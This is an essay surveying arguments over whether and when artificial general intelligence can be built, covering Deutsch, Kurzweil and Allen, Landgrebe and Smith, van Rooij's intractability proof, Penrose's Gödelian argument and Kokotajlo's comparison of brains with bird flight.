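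According to Deutsch, nobody understands creativity, by which he means the ability to create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. In his view, people guess at an explanation rather than extract it from data, then look for its faults and guess again. Deutsch had seen thousands of dates that began with 19. A mind that merely expected the past to continue would have been surprised when they began with 20, but Deutsch was not, because he knew what the digits meant.

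Readers in the forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that the essay's example only defeats a learner that has seen nothing except dates. A program that had also learned arithmetic would expect 2000 to follow 1999. One reader argued that creativity is just a search through possible ideas, which experience makes more efficient. Another answered that this was correct but no more helpful than saying dark matter is "just physics", since nobody had a good way to make a machine search through concepts. The objection weakens Deutsch's claim that learning from data cannot produce explanations, but a general description of creativity is still far from enough to write a working program.

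He wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. But he thought the answer could not be all that difficult. Humans have this ability and apes lack it, so the information behind it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore found it plausible that AGI was only one idea away, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Such an idea could come next year or two centuries from now.

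The inference from DNA to a single idea is doubtful. As a participant in the same thread pointed out, intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth could be small, but an engineer who starts with a bare computer has to supply all four. The genetic evidence suggests that apes are close to human intelligence, but it is little help in judging how close machines are.

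Deutsch also rejects most of the evidence that forecasters use. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists the claim that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI". If he is right, a program that gets better at exams or coding is no nearer to AGI, and the AI Futures Project cannot date AGI by extrapolating such gains. But if no measurement of today's systems bears on how far away AGI is, their failures do not show that it is distant either.

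Universality also limits what "surpassing human intelligence" could mean. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argued that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so a human brain can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory. He concluded that AGIs could not be as far above people as people are above insects, and he expected technology to give people the same speed and memory as AGIs. His argument weakens the forecast less than it may seem to, because a thought that would take a person ten thousand years is out of reach in practice, and a machine that produced it in an afternoon would have surpassed that person by any ordinary standard.

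He and Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, agreed that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, because knowledge comes partly from experiments. Doctors have to wait to see whether a treatment works, no matter how quickly an AI came up with it. An AI would likewise have to do experiments to improve its hardware. This is a reason to expect slower growth after AGI arrives, though it applies less to fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can do much of the checking.

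### The complexity brake

Deutsch blamed bad philosophy for the lack of progress, while Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves blamed how hard the brain is to understand. They were answering Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress keeps speeding up. He calculated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years, and he expected a *singularity*, in which machines surpass all human capabilities, by about 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) granted that this might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

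AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by the group that ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, lays out their reasoning in steps:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045.
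4. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

The *complexity brake* is their main support for the third step. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast between the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, and a computer with its billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) includes their further claim that the closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find between neurons.

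Suppose neuroscientists have explained 100 of the 1,000 mechanisms they know of in the brain. Ten years later they have explained 300, but they now know of 3,000. Someone who counted only the explained mechanisms would see that the number had tripled and might predict success within a few decades, even though neuroscientists still understand only a tenth of the mechanisms they know of.

Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan of its structure does not show how each part behaves. Allen and Greaves also thought that AI researchers were far from building an equivalent from scratch, and that the brake applied to that work too. They added that science advances irregularly. Nobody could have predicted when researchers would discover long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated use.

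Kurzweil (2011) replied the following week in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book whose title Allen had borrowed. Kurzweil had written the book to answer critics who said that Moore's law would end, that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. His main answer on complexity was that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that specifies it. If so, most of the brain's detail must come from a fairly short set of instructions, used repeatedly.

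The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, if the genome contains all of that design. It might not, according to the forum post on Deutsch's essay, because a mother's body could control how genes act in the foetus and so help to shape its brain. Even a short set of instructions can take a long time to decipher, so Kurzweil's answer is better evidence that the task can be finished than that it will be finished by 2045.

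Kurzweil had addressed a similar doubt in a discussion published in 2000. He said that underestimating the brain's complexity by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by only nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that computing power doubled in a little under a year. This is a good reply to the objection that the brain performs more operations than he allowed for, but it doesn't address the objection that the right program is missing. More computing power won't supply that program unless it also makes the program easier to find.

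The brake also has a weakness. When scientists discover 2,000 new mechanisms in the brain, they learn that their old estimate of the work was too low, which is a good reason to distrust the new estimate as well. But the total number of mechanisms does not grow as scientists study the brain, and an engineer may need only some of them. AI Impacts judged that the essay gave too little support for its claims about the pace of research, and that settling them would take comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. Forecasters now have rough measures for AI, such as the length of the tasks it can complete, but nothing similar for how much of the brain remains to explain.

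### What artificial networks leave out

Artificial neurons began as a deliberate simplification. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each brain cell as an on-off logic device, and showed that a network of such cells could do simple calculations. Quanta Magazine reports that they were trying to describe the nervous system and laid the foundation for artificial intelligence by accident. Neuroscientists have since learned how much the description left out, including the variety of real neurons and their wiring, the chemical signals called neuromodulators, and how the nervous system runs a body. The maggot's stretch-sensing neuron, for example, has no counterpart in a network trained only on text.

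Gerald Loeb (2015), a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, observed in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* that chip makers could soon pack as many transistors onto silicon as there are neurons in a brain, and that futurologists took this as a sign that machines were catching up. But a single neuron handles information in a far more complicated way than a transistor does. The many types of neuron and their connections result from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and they develop and learn through genetically controlled processes whose complexity scientists are only beginning to see. Neuroscientists, he wrote, were meanwhile "moving the goalposts of real intelligence".

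Loeb compared this to space travel. As engineers went from propeller planes to jets to rockets, writers imagined that people would soon colonise the universe. Meanwhile, astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so that goal became more distant even though the vehicles had improved. Likewise, he expected that by the time engineers built electronic neurons that match today's picture of real ones, neuroscientists would be studying subtler details that nobody has yet observed.

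The comparison works only if the goal is to reproduce everything in the brain. Discovering distant galaxies did not move the Moon further away, and astronauts reached it without a complete map of the universe. Engineers might likewise reach human-level intelligence without reproducing every detail of the brain, and Loeb's list of differences does not settle how many details are needed. He also conceded that dense networks of "1950s style neurons" would probably make whole professions obsolete even if engineers never improved on them. Someone who defines AGI by the jobs it can do could accept everything he wrote about neurons and still expect AGI soon.

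Other people who study these differences do not treat them as limits on AI. Quanta Magazine presents the brain's diverse cells and complex wiring as features that could show how to improve AI. A difference between brains and networks is an objection to a forecast only if someone also argues that intelligence depends on it.

### Naming the gap

Some critics name a property that a machine must have to match people and argue that present methods cannot supply it. Pearl makes this argument about cause and effect, and others make it about how few examples a child needs to learn a new word. Such objections are more useful than a general appeal to mystery because engineers can work on a specific property and both sides can test for it.

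Deutsch developed his point about creativity into an objection of this kind in his 2019 essay. It concerns the standard way to build an AI system, which is to define an objective that a computer can test and train the program to meet it. Gradient descent works this way, using a measure of error. In chess, Deutsch's example, the possible continuations of a game form a tree too large to search completely, and every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to the branches most likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. This method works well when the goal never changes, but a person can decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, invent a new game, or stop playing.

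Deutsch concluded that a thinking being revises its objectives as it learns, so nobody can write down in advance a test that its output must pass. He did not think human judges could provide one either by conversing with a program until it seemed like a person. That would work only if a program that fooled the judges for longer was closer to being a person, and he saw no reason to expect this. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test for AGI proposed by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations".

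Evolution is a problem for this argument because natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced people who choose their own aims, including celibacy. Deutsch's own history of the human mind makes the problem worse. He argues that creativity evolved because our ancestors needed it to understand and copy what their elders did, not because it helped them innovate, which they hardly did for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, a process that favoured good copying produced general creativity as a by-product, and training a network to predict human writing might conceivably do the same. Deutsch considered the idea of evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected that the experiment would be deeply immoral because of the suffering it would cause, but he did not say that it would fail.

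One can also resist the argument by denying that AGI needs to choose its own goals. In the dialogue Walker hosted, Pinker suggested that people could set a machine the problem of finding a new melody or a new cure without giving it any wish for freedom. Deutsch answered that a creative machine could not be obedient, and that he would not call an obedient one general. He said a thinker pursuing a hard problem must be able to drop any assumption, including assumptions about what is worth pursuing. Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". An obedient machine that discovered cures faster than every medical researcher would fail Deutsch's definition of AGI but would still meet a definition based on contribution to science.

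### What each argument would prove

These critics use three arguments and often move from one to another within a few sentences. The simplest is that we don't understand the brain. Even if builders must understand the brain first, this argument proves only that AGI cannot arrive before an adequate science of the brain does. To put AGI decades away, the critic must also forecast progress in neuroscience. If Allen and Greaves are right that each discovery reveals more to explain, that forecast is as hard to make as Kurzweil's.

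An argument that AGI requires a specific property can prove more about present methods. Suppose that AGI must be able to revise its own objectives, that today's systems cannot do so, and that no amount of further training will give them the ability. Then larger versions of these systems will never be AGI, and a forecaster who relies on them is mistaken. The date of AGI would depend on how long it takes to find a method that works, which could be a short time if, as Deutsch guesses, one idea may be enough. The argument would be refuted if a network acquired the property through ordinary training, or if a system without it did all the work that was supposed to need it.

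One can doubt the forecast dates without taking a view on how to build a mind. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist Myers (2010) objected to Kurzweil's claim that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. The length of the period made no difference to him, because Kurzweil had given no good reason for naming any date. Past predictions support Myers. Deutsch notes that in 1968 the writer Arthur C. Clarke expected thinking machines by 2001. Deutsch uses the example of nuclear power to argue that a creative machine must be free to consider anything, but it also helps explain why such dates fail. If someone in 1900 had asked what knowledge would provide abundant electricity in 2000, nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom, so nobody could have estimated how long it would take to learn them.

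If this doubt is sound, it counts against every confident date, including late ones. Loeb wrote that science cannot anticipate how long it might take to replicate human intelligence, and then advised his readers not to bet on it happening soon. That advice needs another reason, because ignorance does not by itself make an early date improbable. Suppose two people say they have no idea when AGI will arrive, except that it will take between 5 and 320 years. One spreads her probability evenly over those 315 years, which gives the next ten years about 2%. The other thinks it equally likely to take 5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and so on up to 320. There are six such periods, so he gives the next ten years about 17%.

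## The arguments that machines can never match the human mind

Some critics go further than saying that nobody can date AGI. They argue from physics, logic or the theory of computation that no machine will ever match the human mind. These critics claim to know something important about the mind, that it is a kind of system no computer can reproduce, rather than arguing from ignorance about the brain. If they are right, better neuroscience will not help the engineers, and the chance that computers will surpass human intelligence is about zero in every decade. Doubts about the forecast dates alone do not depend on this claim, so disproving it would not weaken them.

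Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of impossibility they involve. A task is *uncomputable* if no program can perform it, however long it runs. It is *intractable* if programs for it exist but would take absurdly long to run. It is *unlearnable* if a good program exists but nobody could find it from a feasible amount of data. He found that a surprising number of these arguments are about learning, even when they sound like claims about what machines can compute.

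### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the broadest of the impossibility arguments, which they first published as a book in 2022 and revised in 2025. Landgrebe is a mathematician and Smith a philosopher. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses the book into four steps:

1. To build AGI, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
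2. Human-level intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. So AGI, at least on computers, is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use the term "complex system" to mean more than a complicated one. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the features they have in mind. Such a system draws energy from outside and does not settle into equilibrium. Its parts keep changing, and so does its boundary with its surroundings. What a part does depends on the context, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. Living things have all of these features. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, such as simple devices, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

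A computer runs algorithms, and in their view every algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, more computing power will not help reproduce its behavior. They describe their position as strict materialism and do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

### The gamble and what it proves

The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. If one person rolls a fair die a million times, the average is close to 3.5, and it is also close to 3.5 if a million people each roll a die once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ.

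Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which suggests that wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who stays in the game wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%. Suppose she starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The average over all possible outcomes is about $13,150, but if she wins 50 rounds and loses 50 she has 52 cents left. A few extraordinarily lucky outcomes account for nearly all of the average.

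Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. A network that makes few errors on its training examples is guaranteed to do well on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future never resembles the past in this way and no training set can be an adequate sample of human intelligence.

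The gamble is an odd example of a process that mathematics cannot model, since two numbers and a coin toss describe it completely. A computer that recorded enough rounds could work out both numbers and then calculate the prospects of the crowd and of the single player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurring patterns that a model needs. So their conclusion does not follow from non-ergodicity alone. It also requires that nothing stable enough to learn underlies human intelligence, but they grant that language models have already learned mostly correct syntax.

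A trained system can also succeed in situations where the general theory does not guarantee that it will. Suppose a program has learned to predict that tomorrow will be about as warm as today. If the climate warms by three degrees over a century, some days will be unlike any in the program's training data, and the guarantee will no longer hold. Its predictions will still be about as good as before, because the relation between one day's temperature and the next will have hardly changed. Whether a trained system copes with a new situation depends on whether what it has learned still holds there, which the general theory does not establish in advance.

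### Whether physics makes every brain simulable

Many defenders of AGI reply, as Deutsch does, that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. The original Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, holds that an idealised computer called a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a mechanical rule. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a stronger version, the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*, which holds that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could.

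Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. They correctly point out that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs the brain's equations and starting state, which nobody can measure for a system of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict what happens in an open environment.

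The difficulty of measurement is a serious objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to AGI. Intelligence cannot depend on the exact state of every particle, because the particles in a brain change with every breath and meal while its owner goes on thinking. The remark about a single path is weaker still, because every human life is also a single path, and a simulated brain would not have to predict its surroundings any better than a real one does.

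Landgrebe and Smith also concede that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. They hold that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice, which is a weaker claim than the "mathematically impossible" of their opening summary. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already found the same shift between weaker and stronger claims in their book. He points out that "we cannot model complex systems" can mean either that no known mathematics can do it or that no mathematics ever could.

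The conclusion that AGI will never exist needs the stronger meaning of "impossible", and Rapaport notes that mathematicians know how to prove that kind of impossibility. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof. For the claim that no future mathematics will help, they rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the physics of their day, which had to wait for calculus.

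### Whether a machine has to model the mind

The argument also assumes that engineers must emulate the human system. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the internal steps of a process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list by quite different methods. He thinks most AI researchers want machines to match human results and do not mind how they do it. The machines also don't need to match any particular person, because their abilities only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

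Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that a self-driving car needs the reliability of a mathematical proof, which is impossible where complex systems are involved. Rapaport answered that human drivers do not have that reliability either. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough, even if it had some that no person would have had.

They replied that they do not demand perfection. They wrote that nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, so we have no idea how to reproduce that ability, even approximately. This is an argument from ignorance, and it works only if nobody can build such an ability without first knowing how it works. They accept that AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than people do, although its makers had no model of a Go player's brain. But they deny that it is intelligent, because it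 cannot solve kinds of problems that are new to it.

That objection concerns how machines handle something new, and experiments can test it. Landgrebe and Smith consider today's benchmarks badly compromised, and they predict that once researchers use constantly renewed tests instead, machines will fail on material absent from their training. This prediction is easier to assess than a claim about all possible mathematics, and a machine that kept passing such tests would be strong evidence against their view.

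### Whether the argument would rule out brains

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. The brain is a physical object, so a physical object already does what they say no machine will do. On their account, the brain does this without an adequate mathematical model of the world, because no such model is available. Acting sensibly in a changing world therefore does not require one, and they need to give another reason why a computer could not also manage without it.

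Simon argues that this reasoning fails on either of two meanings of "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then humans do not cope. If it means something less demanding, a computer might cope too, using rough models that are often wrong. They reply that the argument he attacks is flawed but is not theirs. In their view, people cope because a person is a complex system, and no machine can cope as people do because every machine is a logic system.

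A program's behaviour may be unpredictable even though the parts of the computer running it are predictable. Simon's example is the Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. They replied that such programs merely mimic some aspects of a complex system. But if AGI means a machine that can do a capable person's intellectual work, mimicking the right aspects would be enough.

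Brains also owe their abilities to the past. Natural selection shaped them in environments that no longer exist, and each person draws on what they learned in childhood. People can still handle new situations, so learning from a changing past does not by itself prevent a system from doing so. The concern about training data is still partly justified, because success on familiar cases is weak evidence that a system will handle unfamiliar ones. But it gives no reason to think the difficulty is permanent for machines, since brains have overcome it.

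### Learning human behaviour from examples

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human thought may well be a form of computation, but they deny that anyone can build a computer that matches it in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. It concludes that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys".

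They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Her task, as Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets it out, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

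Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that would be human-like in situation *s*. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that guesses at random succeeds 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), where *n* measures the size of the problem. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Her method does not have to work every time, and its chance of success may shrink in the same way. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be striking.

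The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could do this task quickly could also solve a puzzle that computer scientists believe is intractable. In the puzzle, a source supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which of the two is true.

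Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any source of examples. She could treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, run her method, and try the resulting program on fresh strings. If the program did clearly better than guessing, there would have to be a pattern. If it failed repeatedly, there would almost certainly be none. She would have solved the puzzle quickly, which some widely held assumptions in computer science rule out. If those assumptions are true, no such method exists.

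Guerzhoy objects to the words "any source of examples". The reduction works only if the learning method succeeds on every distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that succeeds on one distribution, the record of what people do, which is highly structured. People who play chess follow the rules, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. A method that exploited this structure could learn human behaviour and still be useless on the puzzle. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn everything that an efficient program can do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

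Guerzhoy shows that something is wrong with the proof by applying it to a different subject. If each situation is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and each behaviour is the right label, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then also show that no machine can learn to classify those pictures, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same steps would even rule out a machine learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, a task that takes a few lines of code.

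Van Rooij's side can point out that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy considers this restriction far too weak because it still admits strings of symbols that no person would produce. Van Rooij and Guest do not seem to have published a direct reply to him, though they kept writing about the dangers of AI in psychology in a 2026 article that Radboud University announced.

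One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard as the puzzle. People can, for instance, follow algorithms that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the examples include the written steps, the learning problem may become easy. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key and the examples leave out the key, neither a machine nor a human observer could learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the unlearnable part matters.

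It would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some kinds of solution over others. The network that learned to classify ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, van Rooij left room for such bias when he presented the theorem in a talk. Learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable, the report says, "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Evolution has built such assumptions into a child who learns to behave like the people around her. Guerzhoy admits that engineers may never find equally good ones, and he does not claim to have proved that AGI is learnable.

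Even a sound proof of this type would be hard to apply to a forecast. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, intractability results mostly describe how the work required by a fully general method grows as problems get larger. A brain has a fixed size, and an approximate answer is often good enough. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through every possible set of towns, but delivery companies plan good routes every day.

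Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible time, then either our ancestors acquired it through an astronomically unlikely accident or the usual assumptions about which problems are intractable are wrong. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described makes such an accident harder to dismiss, but their evidence from crows and octopuses suggests that at least some of the abilities involved could evolve without so much luck. The theorem is also about learning from examples of human behaviour, so it does not cover a machine built in another way, such as by copying a brain.

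### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument, which develops an earlier one by Lucas, starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems one after another. If a formal system F can express ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that in effect states "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false. So if F is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

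Penrose argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, so she knows something that F cannot prove, and that the same goes for any other system proposed as a description of her mind. He concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure in order to ascertain mathematical truth" (quoted in *Paradigms for computation*).

The usual reply is that the mathematician can tell that G is true only if she already knows that F is sound. She may know this about a short list of axioms for arithmetic, but she could hardly know it about a program that captured everything a human mathematician can do, which might consist of billions of numbers that nobody understands. Without that knowledge, she can establish only that *if* F is sound then G is true, and a computer can derive that too. Simon also doubts the argument's central premise.

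Penrose's own wording leaves open the possibility that mathematicians may be using a procedure that is sound but can't be known to be sound, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. Real mathematicians do make mistakes, and *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) lists Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried about claims that assume human infallibility. Large neural networks also make mistakes, so comparing one with a person doesn't require treating it as a sound formal system. Even *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025), which argues that present neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale, includes an appendix against the Gödelian argument.

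Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to familiar computers, not to every possible machine. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose thinks human thought may be, in some sense, a computational process that a Turing machine cannot carry out. Chalmers suggested that engineers who discovered the process might build it into a new kind of device.

### Nicolelis on the uncomputable brain

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for experiments in which monkeys moved robot arms with signals from their brains, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), written with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel, he argued that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. He thinks the brain's most important abilities come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. Those cells also produce continuously varying electromagnetic fields that in turn affect the cells, and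 he doubts that any digital program could capture this.

Unpredictable behaviour can still be computable, though. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a given day two months from now, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. They can still run a computer model that produces realistic storms and seasons. In the same way, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the brain it copied and still think just as well. Continuous quantities need not be an obstacle either. A computer can represent them to as many decimal places as its memory allows, and beyond a certain point the rounding error is probably smaller than the brain's own random noise.

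Nicolelis could still be right. Mathematicians have found differential equations (equations that describe continuous change) whose solutions no computer can calculate, and Simon mentions this work as a possible basis for arguments about the brain. To use this work, Nicolelis would have to show that such equations describe the brain and that intelligence depends on the part no computer can calculate. He would also have to show that no other design could produce the same abilities, since a machine would not have to simulate a brain to match the human mind.

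## Whether building intelligence requires understanding the brain

Ignorance about the brain delays AGI only if people must understand the brain before they can build a machine that matches it. Turing thought they could build one without that understanding, and Good thought they would need to know more first, but neither had much evidence. Today both sides can look at how earlier inventions came about and at existing AI systems.

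### Birds and brains

The usual precedent is the aeroplane. Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) works out the comparison in detail through two imaginary debates, one about AI and the other about flying machines in the late 1800s. In both, a speaker called Shorty expects success soon and another called Longs doesn't.

Shorty argues that a brain is a giant neural network, so a giant artificial network should be able to do what a brain does. He thinks the key variables are the network's size and how long it trains. The largest network in 2021 was about a thousandth of the size of a human brain, but networks were growing quickly. Once computers can train a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime (the "lifetime anchor"), Shorty expects the remaining details to take a few years. He argues similarly that the key variable for flight is how much power an engine delivers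 for its weight, and that once engines outdo bird muscle, a flying machine should follow within a few years.

Longs replies by listing differences between the natural thing and the artificial one. Kokotajlo took several of the points about brains from a friend's comments on his draft and wrote a matching one about birds for each.

| Longs on brains | Longs on birds |
|---|---|
| Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, and brains probably learn in some other way | Flying machines have propellers and fixed wings, and birds flap |
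| A diagram of neurons and connection strengths may leave out details that matter, such as the chemistry inside each cell | A diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces may leave out details that matter, such as the air that seeps between feathers |
| Brains grow new neurons and reassign regions after an injury | Birds grow new feathers and flesh, and adapt after an injury |
| Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why | Birds soar for long distances without flapping, and nobody knows how |
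| Evolution needed billions of generations to produce humans | Evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds |

A sceptic could have made every objection in the right-hand column in 1895, eight years before the Wright brothers flew.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the decisive variable before he had seen any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' motor and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect data on other engines, mostly from before 1910. Their ratios had steadily improved, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had previously heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in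 which it was invented.

Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and the value for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo argues that correcting these faults would hardly change the graph. But he also estimates that a fit person's muscles deliver about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's, so the first aeroplanes may have had the first engines that were much better than a person pedalling. The graph therefore cannot show whether flight required engines as good as bird muscle or only engines much better than human muscle.

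### What a complicated organ is evidence of

Kokotajlo's main argument, which doesn't depend on the engine data, is that the human brain would look the same even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, were enough for human-level AI. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to attack. Natural selection therefore favours instincts and compact, specialised circuits, even if a large, simple brain could do the same work. Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability and serve only to make people pursue survival and reproduction.

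So we should expect a complicated and mysterious brain whether or not a simple design would work, and Kokotajlo calls the brain's complexity "almost zero evidence" that AI will be hard to build. It does count slightly against simple designs, because evolution might have found one if it would work. Suppose evolution had a 5% chance of producing a simple brain if simple designs work, and no chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, so someone who was 50% confident that simple designs work should drop to about 49%. If evolution's chance was 50% instead, she should drop to 33%. Kokotajlo gives good reasons to expect complexity even if simple designs work, which makes the smaller change more plausible.

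He adds that extra computing power makes the design problem easier, because engineers can use it to search for designs and to build systems so large that cruder designs succeed. But not every failed design will work when enlarged. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times more powerful.

Kokotajlo's example of a crude design was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft steady. A powerful enough engine would have lifted the craft off the ground, but somebody would still have had to work out how to balance it.

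### Repairing the critics' argument

The argument that Kokotajlo rejects goes like this. The brain has some important property X, nobody knows how to give X to an AI, and evolution took a long time to produce it, so powerful AI is not near. He thinks critics can repair it if they also show two things:

1. Powerful AI probably requires X.
2. Engineers will not find X soon after their networks reach the necessary size and training time.

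He means "transformative" AI, which could manage a corporation or design new chips but might still be worse than people at some things. Critics need both claims. Aeroplanes never had to flap or use energy as sparingly as birds do. They did need a way to steer and balance, but the Wrights found one.

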